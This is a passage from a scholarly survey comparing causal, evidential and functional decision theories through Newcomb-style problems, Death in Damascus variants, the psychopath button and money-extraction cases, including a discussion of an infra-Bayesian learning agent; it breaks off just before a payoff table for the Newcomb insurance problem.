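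An evidentialist can reply, as Ahmed does in the betting case, that her choice should be judged by what she can foresee when she makes it. Once the coin has landed tails, "Down" foreseeably brings 44 and "Up" only 34. This is a good defence of saying "Down", but an evidentialist who uses it gives up the claim that the richer group must be choosing better, and Schwarz's charge of circularity applies to the rest of her argument.

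Weatherson thinks the argument is really about which theory a person would have been best off adopting at the start. Defenders of rules such as FDT do care about this, so he leaves open whether they can use the argument. They can also make it against evidentialists, who take both boxes when both are transparent, although people who leave the visible $1,000 are usually the ones who find the million. Most evidentialists reply, as Lewis did for two-boxers, that they could do nothing about an empty box.

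## Can whole decision rules be ranked by payoff on neutral terms?

One can rank decision rules by how well their users do, but the ranking depends on choices that already favour one kind of rule. These choices include which problems to count, when to start counting payoffs, and whether to assign rules to people or observe people who already follow them.

The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument compares people who choose differently in a single problem, but a decision rule covers every problem and can affect which ones its users face, as when blackmailers avoid people who never pay. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that the claim "FDT gets the most utility" is ambiguous, because it could be about acts, agents or decision procedures. He compares FDT to rule-consequentialism, a moral theory that says the right act is the one that follows the best set of rules, even if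 another act would have better consequences. Similarly, a decision rule could have the best results overall and still require some acts that turn out badly.

Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to count a rule's effect on which problems its users face, at least when this effect comes from their own dispositions. The question is then which rule an engineer should give an agent so that it does best over its lifetime. The answer depends on the agent's surroundings. If someone offered good options to followers of CDT and only bad ones to followers of FDT, the engineer would be wise not to give the agent FDT.

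It also matters how people came to follow their rules. In one version of the smoking lesion, Neal has the lesion influence people's decision rules. Suppose that people with the lesion mostly follow CDT. Followers of EDT will then get cancer much less often, but converting a follower of CDT to EDT would not protect her. To credit a rule only with what it causes, we must therefore compare how the same people would fare under different rules. That comparison is causal, and an evidentialist may ask why it is the right one.

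### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no rule does best in every possible problem. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", a rule of taking whichever option comes first alphabetically. Its followers would usually do badly. They would get rich if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else, but nobody would count that in the rule's favour.

They therefore compare rules only on "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand, including what she would do in situations that don't arise. They haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. The online essay *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* describes a similar standard class of problems, in which predictors can simulate the agent's actions but have no information about her decision theory.

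The online essay *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* tests this restriction with an "inverse" Newcomb problem. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box only if it forecasts that the agent would take both boxes in the standard problem. Everyone then takes both boxes in the inverse problem, but only two-boxers in the standard problem find the million. A commenter responded with a second inverse, which rewards people who would take one box in the standard problem. If the predictor is always right, the winnings are:

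| Problem | Follower of CDT | Follower of FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Inverse | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Total for these two | $1,002,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Second inverse | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Total for all three | $1,003,000 | $2,002,000 |

CDT is $1,000 ahead after two problems but almost $1 million behind after three. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude both inverse problems because their payoffs depend on what the agent would do in a different problem.

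Another commenter pointed out that a follower of FDT who knew about the inverse problem would take it into account. If she expected to face both the standard problem and the first inverse, she would take both boxes each time and earn $1,002,000 in total, the same as a follower of CDT. If she expected to face only one of them, a policy of one-boxing in the standard problem would gain her $999,000 if she faced it and lose her $1,000,000 if she faced the inverse. She should one-box there if she thinks the standard problem is at least about 0.1% more likely than the inverse. The essay's author thinks they are equally likely, but gives no evidence about what real predictors would reward.

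Fairness is also hard to define precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who has a copy of an FDT follower and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT follower always loses, while followers of other rules might not. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the problem seems unfair to her. They would prefer to compare her result with that of a CDT follower who is punished for acting as his own copy does, but they have no general method for finding such a counterpart to an unfair problem.

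### Does the restriction favour policy-based rules?

Suppose a problem is fair, so that the agent's policy is the only thing about her that affects her payoff. Let V(π) be the average payoff of policy π, counted from before any forecast or observation. Everyone whose rule leads her to follow π then gets V(π) on average. A follower of UDT with accurate prior credences chooses the policy π* with the highest V, so for every policy π that another rule might produce:

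V(π*) ≥ V(π)

UDT therefore can't do worse than another rule on fair problems if one counts payoffs from the beginning. This follows from how the test is defined, so it isn't independent evidence for UDT.

A causalist can reverse the ranking by comparing payoffs after the forecast instead of before it. With two transparent boxes, FDT's policy is worth far more than CDT's before the forecast, but among people who can already see the million, followers of CDT leave with $1,000 more than followers of FDT. Excluding unfair problems doesn't determine which comparison to use.

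Whether Newcomb's problem is fair depends partly on how the predictor works. Yudkowsky and Soares call it fair because the predictor responds only to what people choose, which is plausible if it simulates them. But Neal's statistical predictor relies on facts such as birthplace, so a one-boxer from a group of two-boxers will usually find the opaque box empty. Because her payoff depends on what others in her group do, this version is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. FDT apparently recommends taking both boxes with that predictor, so the definition tends to exclude versions in which people who follow FDT would miss the million.

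The definition is also ambiguous, because "depends" can mean causal or subjunctive dependence. The forecast depends on the agent's choice only subjunctively, and a causalist doesn't accept that this kind of dependence matters to what she should do. She can agree that the predictor isn't biased against her rule and still deny that her winnings depend only on what she does now.

### Greene's experiments

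Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) avoids this difficulty by requiring that a problem's conditions for reward not refer to the theory people use. A problem may still reward or punish people for what they are predicted to do. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because a reliable predictor is one that usually forecasts one-boxing for one-boxers and two-boxing for two-boxers. Greene compares problems that break the condition to a drug trial in which someone poisons all the patients who receive the drug, so that their deaths would not show that the drug was ineffective.

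Greene wants decision theorists to work like engineers when they invent rules and like scientists when they test them. Most of them defend a rule by deriving it from axioms or by appealing to intuitions about cases. Neal, for example, says he supports CDT mainly on the basis of intuitions about how causes work. Greene would look at a rule's results first and infer its foundations afterwards.

He follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied games in which two people who can't communicate win a prize if they both name the same side of a coin. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer heads or tails, so players who follow it pick at random and win half the time. Most real players say heads and do much better. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is rational, whatever its justification.

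Greene's experiments are thought experiments that require an assumption about the agent's beliefs. Nozick said only that the agent is confident in the predictor, and that alone doesn't imply that one-boxers get rich. Greene therefore imagines an agent whose credences match the objective chances and who can calculate without limit. One can then work out how average payoffs change as the experimenter changes the independent variable.

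| What the experimenter varies | What stays fixed | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't influence | Two boxes | Two boxes | Smoke |
| The act | Only what the act gives no evidence about | One box | Two boxes | Abstain, unless the tickle defence works |
| The decision theory | Everything the theory doesn't influence | One box | One box | Smoke |

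The first experiment gives CDT's recommendations and the second gives EDT's. Greene prefers the third. On his success-first approach, the rational act is the one recommended by the decision theory with the best results in the situation being studied. He doubts that any one theory would do best in every situation.

Greene argues that it would be odd for rationality to hold people back once we have removed false beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck. But Lewis disputes this, because he thinks a predictor can make irrational people rich. Greene accepts that someone who judges acts by their effects should admit that rational people sometimes end up worse off. His experiments therefore make the disagreement clearer, but they can't determine whether we should vary acts or theories when comparing payoffs.

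A test of decision theories also needs a starting point. Greene starts it when the agent can adopt a theory, so that the test includes everything her theory could influence. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, her theory can't have influenced it. Greene says that counting the forecast's effects would then test whatever produced the agent, not her own rationality. FDT still recommends one-boxing in that case if the predictor modelled her decision function, so Greene's causal test doesn't support everything FDT recommends.

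He finds similar difficulties with timing in three earlier proposals:

- **David Gauthier** recommended acting on a plan that it would have been best to adopt earlier. He didn't specify how much earlier, and in Newcomb's problem the best plan changes once the predictor has made its forecast.
- **Edward McClennen** counted only plans the agent had actually resolved to follow. An agent who first hears of the predictor when she sees the boxes has made no such resolution, so she takes both.
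- **Christopher Meacham** recommended the strategy that looks best by the agent's initial credences, before she has any evidence. Greene thinks she must then compare strategies causally, or she would give up smoking in the lesion problem.

With a causal comparison, Meacham's agent needs an initial credence that the forecast is still to come. Call it t, and suppose the predictor is perfect. A one-boxing strategy gains $999,000 if the forecast is still to come and loses $1,000 if it has already happened:

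999,000t − 1,000(1 − t) = 1,000,000t − 1,000

She should adopt the one-boxing strategy if t is above 0.001. Greene sees no clear way for someone with no evidence to assign a probability to her place in time. He thinks FDT might solve this problem because it doesn't rely on timing, but he finds none of the existing success-first theories entirely satisfactory.

### Sjölander's measure

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim that one rule outperforms another without defining performance. His June 2026 paper takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one rule, perhaps through education. The policy-maker wants the rule with the highest E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if everyone followed rule d.

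To calculate it, Sjölander uses a structural model, a causal graph whose equations each include an "error term" for all influences outside the graph. An agent is one complete set of values for the error terms, so picking a person at random means picking a set of values at random. Two further variables represent the agent's decision rule and beliefs about the world. Sjölander sets the rule to d for everyone, leaves the error terms unchanged, recalculates the other variables, and takes the average utility.

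Sjölander then proves a result in favour of CDT under two assumptions. Followers of each rule have correct beliefs about the quantities their rule uses, and a rule affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to perform. The proof has three steps:

1. CDT and EDT, as Sjölander defines them, both use averages for the whole population. If everyone has the correct averages, all followers of CDT perform the same act, and so do all followers of EDT.
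2. Because a rule affects utility only through acts, getting everyone to follow a rule that recommends act a has the same average result as getting everyone to do a.
3. Followers of CDT do whichever act would have the best average result if everyone did it. Another rule that has everyone do the same thing can equal that result but not exceed it.

CDT therefore does at least as well as EDT, and does better when the act EDT recommends has a worse average effect, as in the smoking lesion problem.

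A rule can do better than CDT if it lets different people act differently. Suppose smoking is better for 60% of people and worse for 40%, and everyone gets a utility of 1 from their better choice and 0 from their worse one. Under CDT everyone smokes, and the average utility is 0.6. Under Sjölander's personal decision theory, each person does what is best for herself, and the average is 1. He proves that no rule can do better than personal decision theory under his assumptions, but having correct beliefs now requires each person to know exactly what each act would bring her.

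### Sjölander's result for Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem the second assumption may fail, because the predictor may detect signs of how the agent decides. Her rule then affects what is in the opaque box as well as what she takes. Let x be the small prize and z the large one:

E(U(d)) = x × (chance of two-boxing under d) + z × (1 − chance of a two-boxing forecast under d)

Followers of CDT take both boxes, and followers of EDT take one if the forecasts are accurate enough. Let Δ be how much higher the chance of a two-boxing forecast would be if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. EDT's advantage is then:

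E(U(EDT)) − E(U(CDT)) = zΔ − x

With the standard sums, x is $1,000 and z is $1,000,000:

| Δ | Chance of a two-boxing forecast under CDT and EDT (example) | CDT | EDT | EDT's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | $501,000 | $500,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | $101,000 | $900,000 | $799,000 |

The two rules tie when Δ is 0.001. Personal decision theory also recommends two boxes, because for each person the forecast is already fixed. Sjölander assumes that rules that have everyone act the same way lead to the same forecasts. Personal decision theory therefore does exactly as well as CDT, and any rule that has everyone take one box does exactly as well as EDT.

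Δ differs from the predictor's accuracy. Neal's statistical predictor can be quite accurate, but teaching someone a different rule wouldn't change her birthplace, so Δ would be zero and CDT would win by $1,000. If the predictor scans people's brains, teaching them a different rule could change its forecasts, and Δ could be close to 1. The usual description of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify the kind of predictor, so it doesn't determine which rule wins by this measure.

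A rule that randomises could do better than both. Suppose the predictor always forecasts whichever choice is more likely. Someone who takes both boxes 49% of the time would always find the million and average $1,000,490. Nozick excludes this strategy by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for people who choose at random.

Sjölander's measure applies to all rules, but it isn't neutral between causal and evidential standards. It scores a rule by what would happen if someone imposed it. An evidentialist could instead propose E(U | D = d), the average payoff among people who in fact follow rule d. Suppose the predictor uses only birthplace, and forecasts one-boxing for 90% of EDT's followers and 10% of CDT's because the two groups tend to come from different places. EDT's followers average $900,000 and CDT's $101,000, so EDT wins by the evidential measure. CDT wins by Sjölander's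 measure, because changing people's rules wouldn't change any forecasts.

An evidentialist can also object that Sjölander's test has followers of EDT rely on correlations from before the policy-maker intervened. If she knew that everyone had just been taught EDT and that the forecasts hadn't changed, she would no longer treat her choice as evidence about what is in the box, and she would take both boxes.

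A causalist can accept EDT's $799,000 advantage when Δ is 0.8. The policy-maker acts before the forecast, so CDT itself would recommend teaching people a one-boxing rule. The measure doesn't separately assess the choice of someone whose boxes are already filled.

### A computer agent in Newcomb's problem

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested a computer agent on Newcomb's problem. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that can't assign reasonable probabilities to all the possibilities. Such an agent considers a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

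The transparent box contained $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α read that policy and forecast one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward works out as:

11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

If α is above 0.55, the reward rises with p, so the agent should always take one box, and below 0.55 it should always take both. At 90% accuracy, for example, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $2. Aryal and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 episodes and found that their agent chose the best policy on each side of the threshold and earned the corresponding reward.

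They conclude that their agent outperforms agents that follow classical decision theories, but they report no simulations of CDT or EDT on this problem. By their own account, a follower of EDT would also take one box, and would then earn as much as their agent. They object that EDT recommends one box for the wrong reason, but comparing rewards can't show this.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so in this experiment, as they write, "there is nothing to be learned". The agent's worst-case reasoning wasn't needed either, because with a single known environment the worst case is the same as the ordinary expected value. The agent one-boxes because it evaluates policies, taking into account that the forecast depends on the policy it chooses.

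It also chooses its policy before the predictor reads that policy, and at that point a follower of CDT would choose one-boxing too. The experiment therefore doesn't test the disputed choice, which comes after the prediction.

In another of their experiments, the agent did have to learn, and its ranking depended on the environment. It repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out more often. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying machine also sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with a Bayesian one, which starts with a probability that the world is risky and maximises expected reward. They measured how far each fell short of what an agent with full knowledge would expect to earn:

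| Worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's initial credence in a risky world | Its median shortfall | Infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better when the Bayesian agent badly underestimated the risk, and far worse when the world was usually safe and the Bayesian agent knew it. Ranking the two methods overall would require knowing how often agents face each kind of situation.

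Experiments like these can show whether a program finds the policy that earns the most by a given measure, and how much it loses when its assumptions are wrong, but they can't show that the measure is the right standard of rationality. Suppose two programs play Newcomb's problem many times against a reliable predictor and see what was in both boxes after each round. One compares its average winnings when it took one box with its average when it took both, and learns to take one. The other calculates what each choice would have paid with that round's boxes, finds that taking both always pays $1,000 more, and learns to take both. Both programs can have accurate records, and more rounds wouldn't show which comparison a rational agent should use.

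## Are causal rules coherent?

One can rank decision rules by their payoffs only after deciding how to compare those payoffs, so critics of CDT have also looked for faults that its own followers would have to admit. They call a rule incoherent if no set of credences and utilities fits the preferences it produces, if it leaves an agent no option she can settle on, or if it leads her to accept offers that together lose her money. CDT can produce consistent preferences, but it may give its followers unstable advice and cost them money if someone can predict what they will do.

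### Representation theorems

A representation theorem derives an agent's credences and utilities from her preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem shows that if her preferences among acts meet certain constraints, some probability function and utility function give expected utilities that rank the acts as she does. One constraint is transitivity, which requires her to prefer A to C if she prefers A to B and B to C.

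Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954. In his framework, an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and each state has the same probability whichever act the agent is considering. Savage's axioms don't determine which states to use. If the states in Newcomb's problem are the possible contents of the opaque box, two-boxing has the higher expected utility whatever their probabilities. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the same formula makes one-boxing worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Causalists reject the second description because the agent influences whether the predictor is right, but the requirement that states be outside the agent's influence is an addition to Savage's axioms.

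Richard Jeffrey's theorem, which uses mathematics by Ethan Bolker, treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. The agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome learning that they were true. The value of an act is then its expected utility under EDT. The theorem usually determines credences and utilities less precisely than Savage's does, because several pairs of them can fit the same preferences.

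Brad Armendt proved a theorem for CDT in the 1980s, and in 1999 James Joyce proved a more general one that covers both CDT and EDT. Joyce's theorem concerns what an agent believes and prefers when she supposes that she performs an act, and it allows different kinds of supposition. Conditioning on the act gives EDT's formula, while imaging on it, which leaves the contents of the boxes unchanged, gives CDT's.

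Joyce's theorem shows that causal expected utility has the same kind of mathematical foundation as evidential expected utility. It can't show which is rational, because anyone applying it has to choose the kind of supposition, which is what causalists and evidentialists disagree about. Savage's theorem similarly leaves open the choice of states. Jeffrey's theorem does lead specifically to EDT's formula, but a causalist can deny that a rational agent should rank acts by how welcome the news of them would be.

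Some other results do single out CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Bacon that only CDT maximises the expectation of an act's actual value, and another by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information. Bacon takes the expectation of actual value to be the basic quantity that should guide action, but an evidentialist can accept his proof and reject that premise.

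### Death in Damascus

These theorems describe an agent whose credences are settled, but in some problems her credences change as she makes up her mind. Gibbard and Harper's example is a story of a meeting with Death, and Levinstein and Soares assign numbers to it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

A woman in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay where she is or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death predicted yesterday which city she would be in, and he must go there whatever she does now. She will die if they are in the same city and survive if they aren't. She values her life at $1,000 and knows that Death's predictions are always right.

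Let p be her credence that she will stay. It is also her credence that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, her options have these values:

- Stay: 1,000 × (1 − p)
- Flee: 1,000 × p − 1

If she is certain that she will stay, staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth $999. If she is certain that she will flee, fleeing is worth −$1 and staying is worth $1,000. Whichever city she settles on, the other looks better, so neither option is ratifiable. EDT avoids this problem. Under EDT, staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1, so she stays and dies without spending the dollar on fleeing.

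Arntzenius and Joyce use a model of deliberation that Brian Skyrms published in 1990 to explain how CDT can give advice here. This is a better answer than concluding that CDT gives none, which would mean it is not a general theory of rational choice. Suppose the woman starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Fleeing is then worth $899 and staying only $100. Joyce thinks she shouldn't act on these figures yet, because they are evidence about what she will do. She expects to do what looks best, so seeing that fleeing looks better should make her more confident that she will flee, and therefore more confident that Death will be in Aleppo. She should take this readily available evidence into account and calculate again.

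The exact size of each revision doesn't matter much, provided she becomes more confident of the option that looks better without becoming certain of it at once. To illustrate, suppose she shifts her credence by one percentage point for every $40 of difference between the options:

| Round | Credence that she will stay | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | $100 | $899 |
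| 2 | 0.70 | $300 | $699 |
| 3 | 0.60 | $400 | $599 |
| 4 | 0.55 | $450 | $549 |
| Equilibrium | 0.5005 | $499.50 | $499.50 |

At the equilibrium the two options are equally good, and recalculating gives her no reason to change her credences. Causalists disagree about what she should do. Joyce says she may go to either city. Arntzenius thinks CDT only tells her what to believe at the end of deliberation and doesn't determine which act is rational. Levinstein and Soares find Arntzenius's view unattractive because they want a decision theory to guide action.

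If she can decide by a mental coin toss, she will want a coin that keeps her in Damascus with probability 0.5005. If that probability were 0.6, for example, Death would more likely be in Damascus and fleeing would look better. Levinstein and Soares assume that Death can foresee how the coin will land, so she dies wherever she goes. Just under half the time, she also pays $1 to die in Aleppo. They ask why she should pay when she knows that it won't save her. A causalist will answer that if she dies in Aleppo, she would have lived had she stayed in Damascus.

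Deliberational CDT therefore gives her stable beliefs but not a stable choice. On the road to Aleppo she will again have evidence that she should have stayed. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) takes up the same problem using a deliberational theory by Huttegger that is meant to reconcile the recommendations of EDT and CDT.

Some philosophers think instability disqualifies a rule. Neal discusses a proposal by Spencer and Wells that a rule should use only quantities to which the agent has "stable access". An agent has stable access to a quantity if she can know that a particular option maximises it, and would still know this on the supposition that she takes that option. Causal expected utility fails this test in the Damascus case. EDT passes because it evaluates each act on the supposition that the agent performs it. But stability alone is a weak reason to favour a rule,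 since always taking the alphabetically first option is stable too. A causalist can also attribute the instability to the situation, because whichever city the woman chooses, her choice is evidence that the other would have been safer.

### The psychopath button

In Damascus both options lead to death, so it is hard to call either one wrong. Andy Egan's Psychopath Button (2007) has an option that most people think is clearly wrong. A man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he doesn't want to die.

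Egan's argument doesn't depend on exact utilities, but figures make it easier to follow. Suppose that leaving the button alone is worth 0 to the agent, surviving in a world without psychopaths is worth 10, and dying is worth −90. If c is his credence that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth 10 × (1 − c) − 90 × c, or 10 − 100c. Suppose also that 95% of people who would press are psychopaths, compared with 1% of those who wouldn't. If b is his credence that he will press, then c = 0.95b + 0.01 × (1 − b).

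| Credence that he will press (b) | Credence that he is a psychopath (c) | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.057 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 0.096 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | −38 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −85 | 0 |

If the agent starts out sure that he won't press the button, a single causal calculation favors pressing it. Egan considers pressing irrational because it would give the agent excellent evidence that he is about to die. Under EDT, pressing is worth −85, so he doesn't press.

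The deliberational reply helps here. As the man becomes more inclined to press, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath, which makes pressing less attractive. He reaches equilibrium when he is about 90% confident that he won't press. Levinstein and Soares accept that this is close to the right result. But the two options are equally good at equilibrium, so Joyce's view still seems to permit pressing. If many people in his position pressed 9.6% of the time, they would average about −8.1, whereas people who never pressed would get 0.

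Levinstein and Soares make a similar complaint about Joyce's Murder Lesion case. An agent must decide whether to shoot a despot. A brain lesion makes people more willing to shoot but makes their hands shake, so they miss. Missing is worth −30, hitting 10 and not shooting 0, and she is in equilibrium when her credence that she has the lesion is 0.25. If almost everyone who shot had the lesion and almost nobody else did, followers of CDT would shoot about a quarter of the time and average −7.5, when they could have had 0 by never shooting. A causalist will reply that refusing to shoot doesn't remove a lesion, just as giving up smoking doesn't in the standard lesion case.

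FDT doesn't give a clear answer in these cases until someone specifies what depends on the agent's decision function. Levinstein and Soares suggest that being a psychopath consists partly in how one would act, so a follower of FDT doesn't press the button because pressing it would make her a psychopath. But in one version of Murder Lesion, where the lesion can override her reasoning, they conclude that she shoots. She uses the lesion's 20% frequency in the population, so she values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 whenever her reasoning controls the act.

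### A coin that Death can't predict

Ahmed changed the Damascus story in 2014 to give the woman a chance to escape. Fleeing is now free, and a merchant offers her a truly random coin for $1, which she can toss to decide where to go. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. She will certainly die if she doesn't buy it, but has an even chance of surviving if she does.

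Levinstein and Soares show that she refuses the coin under the deliberational versions of CDT. If p is her credence that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − p) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × p. These add up to $1,000, so at least one is always worth $500 or more. The coin sends her to each city half the time, so it is worth ½ × $1,000 − $1 = $499 wherever Death is.

| | Value under CDT at equilibrium (p = 0.5) | Value under EDT |
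|---|---|---|
| Stay | $500 | $0 |
| Flee | $500 | $0 |
| Buy the coin | $499 | $499 |

A follower of CDT refuses to spend a dollar on an even chance of survival, although she knows that people who refuse always die. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causalists would refuse in practice. They conclude that CDT recognises too few kinds of dependence, and that Death's location depends on her decision even though her decision doesn't cause it. They don't adopt EDT, because they think it treats irrelevant correlations as reasons to act.

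The coin case is a strong objection to the versions of CDT that Joyce and Arntzenius defend, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Levinstein and Soares draw. Neither staying in Damascus nor fleeing to Aleppo dominates buying the coin, because buying it is much better than staying if Death is in Damascus and much better than fleeing if he is in Aleppo. A causalist could therefore buy the coin without giving up dominance, and Levinstein and Soares allow in a note that some other version of CDT might recommend this.

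They offer another case, Death on Olympus, as a counterexample to every standard version. The woman can now also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which she values at $1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

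Both cities dominate Olympus, so followers of CDT go to one of them and get nothing. Followers of EDT and FDT climb Olympus and get $500. This case tests dominance directly, so it adds little to Newcomb's problem. Someone who takes both boxes because she can't influence the prediction will also say that she can't influence where Death has decided to go.

### A seller who predicts the buyer

A follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem misses out on a fortune but loses none of her own money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case, Adversarial Offer, in which she would hand money to someone even though she could walk away.

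A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both of them think she has a 75% chance of being right. He has no way to randomise that she can't foresee. His profit depends on her prediction as follows:

| Seller's prediction | Buys box 1 | Buys box 2 | Buys nothing |
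|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $0 |
| Box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $0 |
| Nothing | $2 | $2 | $0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that she predicted box 1, box 2 and nothing. Box 1 contains $3 unless she predicted that he would buy it, and the same goes for box 2:

- Credence that box 1 is full: p₀ + p₂
- Credence that box 2 is full: p₀ + p₁

Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these two credences add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. At least one of them must therefore be ½ or more, and the corresponding box has an expected content of at least ½ × $3 = $1.50. The box costs $1, so under CDT he expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. He therefore buys a box whatever his credences are.

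Whichever box the buyer chooses, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted that choice and left the box empty. He pays $1 and gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so he loses an average of 25 cents. If he follows EDT or another rule that recommends one-boxing, he calculates this loss in advance and buys nothing.

The two calculations differ because the causal one includes occasions when he doesn't buy the box. Suppose he is sure to buy one of the two boxes and thinks he is equally likely to buy either. Box 1 is full 25% of the time when he buys it and 75% of the time when he buys box 2. His overall credence that box 1 is full is therefore ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.75 = ½. That is correct overall but too high when he buys box 1. After paying for a box, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

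Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller needs only better than 50% accuracy, rather than 75%, if she adjusts the prize. At 55%, for example, she could put $2.10 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. He would value at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the box he bought would be worth only 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average.

### Paying to avoid one's own choice

A causalist could object that "expected loss" is disputed, since the buyer expects a profit by his own calculation. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extended the case to make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer knows he will face the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her 20 cents. She hasn't tried to predict what he will do on Monday, and he can't commit to a plan for Tuesday.

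On Monday the buyer knows that he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead. He predicts Tuesday's purchase as he would predict someone else's, and he expects to lose 25 cents on it. Paying 20 cents is better, so under CDT he pays. He has then lost 20 cents for certain, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The problem is the purchase he expects to make, not the payment on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he would also pay if he followed EDT on Monday and knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday.

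### Can a causalist avoid the loss?

People are fairly easy to predict even when they try not to be, which counts against a possible causalist reply that a real follower of CDT would be too unpredictable to exploit. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in people's moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who had read the code of a deterministic computer program could predict it completely.

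Tossing a coin would protect the buyer, since he would then get a full box at least half the time. But under orthodox CDT he never strictly prefers to toss one, and he has no reason to if one box looks even slightly better. The seller can also discourage tossing by watching him and emptying both boxes if he does it. Tossing the coin would then cause him a loss, so under CDT he chooses a box without it.

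Requiring ratifiability doesn't help either, because no option in the basic case is ratifiable. If the buyer supposes he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he supposes he will buy nothing, both look like bargains.

The causalist could instead accept the payment on Monday as a harmless case of valuing things differently at different times. CDT already recommends paying to commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, but taking both boxes afterwards. EDT's recommendations shift in a similar way when both boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in those cases the follower of CDT loses her influence over the box in the meantime, and the follower of EDT sees what is in it. The seller had already made her prediction on Sunday, so nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the buyer values the purchase differently only because it has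 become his present choice.

They also consider a modified rule, policy-CDT, under which he carries out on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday. "Buy nothing" costs him 20 cents less than "opt out" whatever the seller predicted, so he refuses Monday's offer and avoids the certain loss. But if Tuesday's sale is the only decision, the rule makes no difference, and he still buys a box and loses 25 cents on average.

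Policy-CDT also gives weight to irrelevant decisions. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the plan she would have committed to before her first decision, she takes one box. If she had no decision to make about the peppermint, her first decision would come after the scan, and she would take both boxes. It is also unclear what the rule recommends if the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and beliefs, makes Monday's decision for him.

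### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed uses another two-stage problem to answer a common argument for two-boxing. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post on his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the argument rests on the principle that one should not choose an act that one knows would make one worse off than some identifiable alternative. One-boxing violates this principle because two-boxing would have brought $1,000 more. Ahmed argues that any reason to accept the principle for single acts is also a reason to accept it for sequences of acts.

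In his Newcomb insurance problem, the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Neal sets out the total payoffs:

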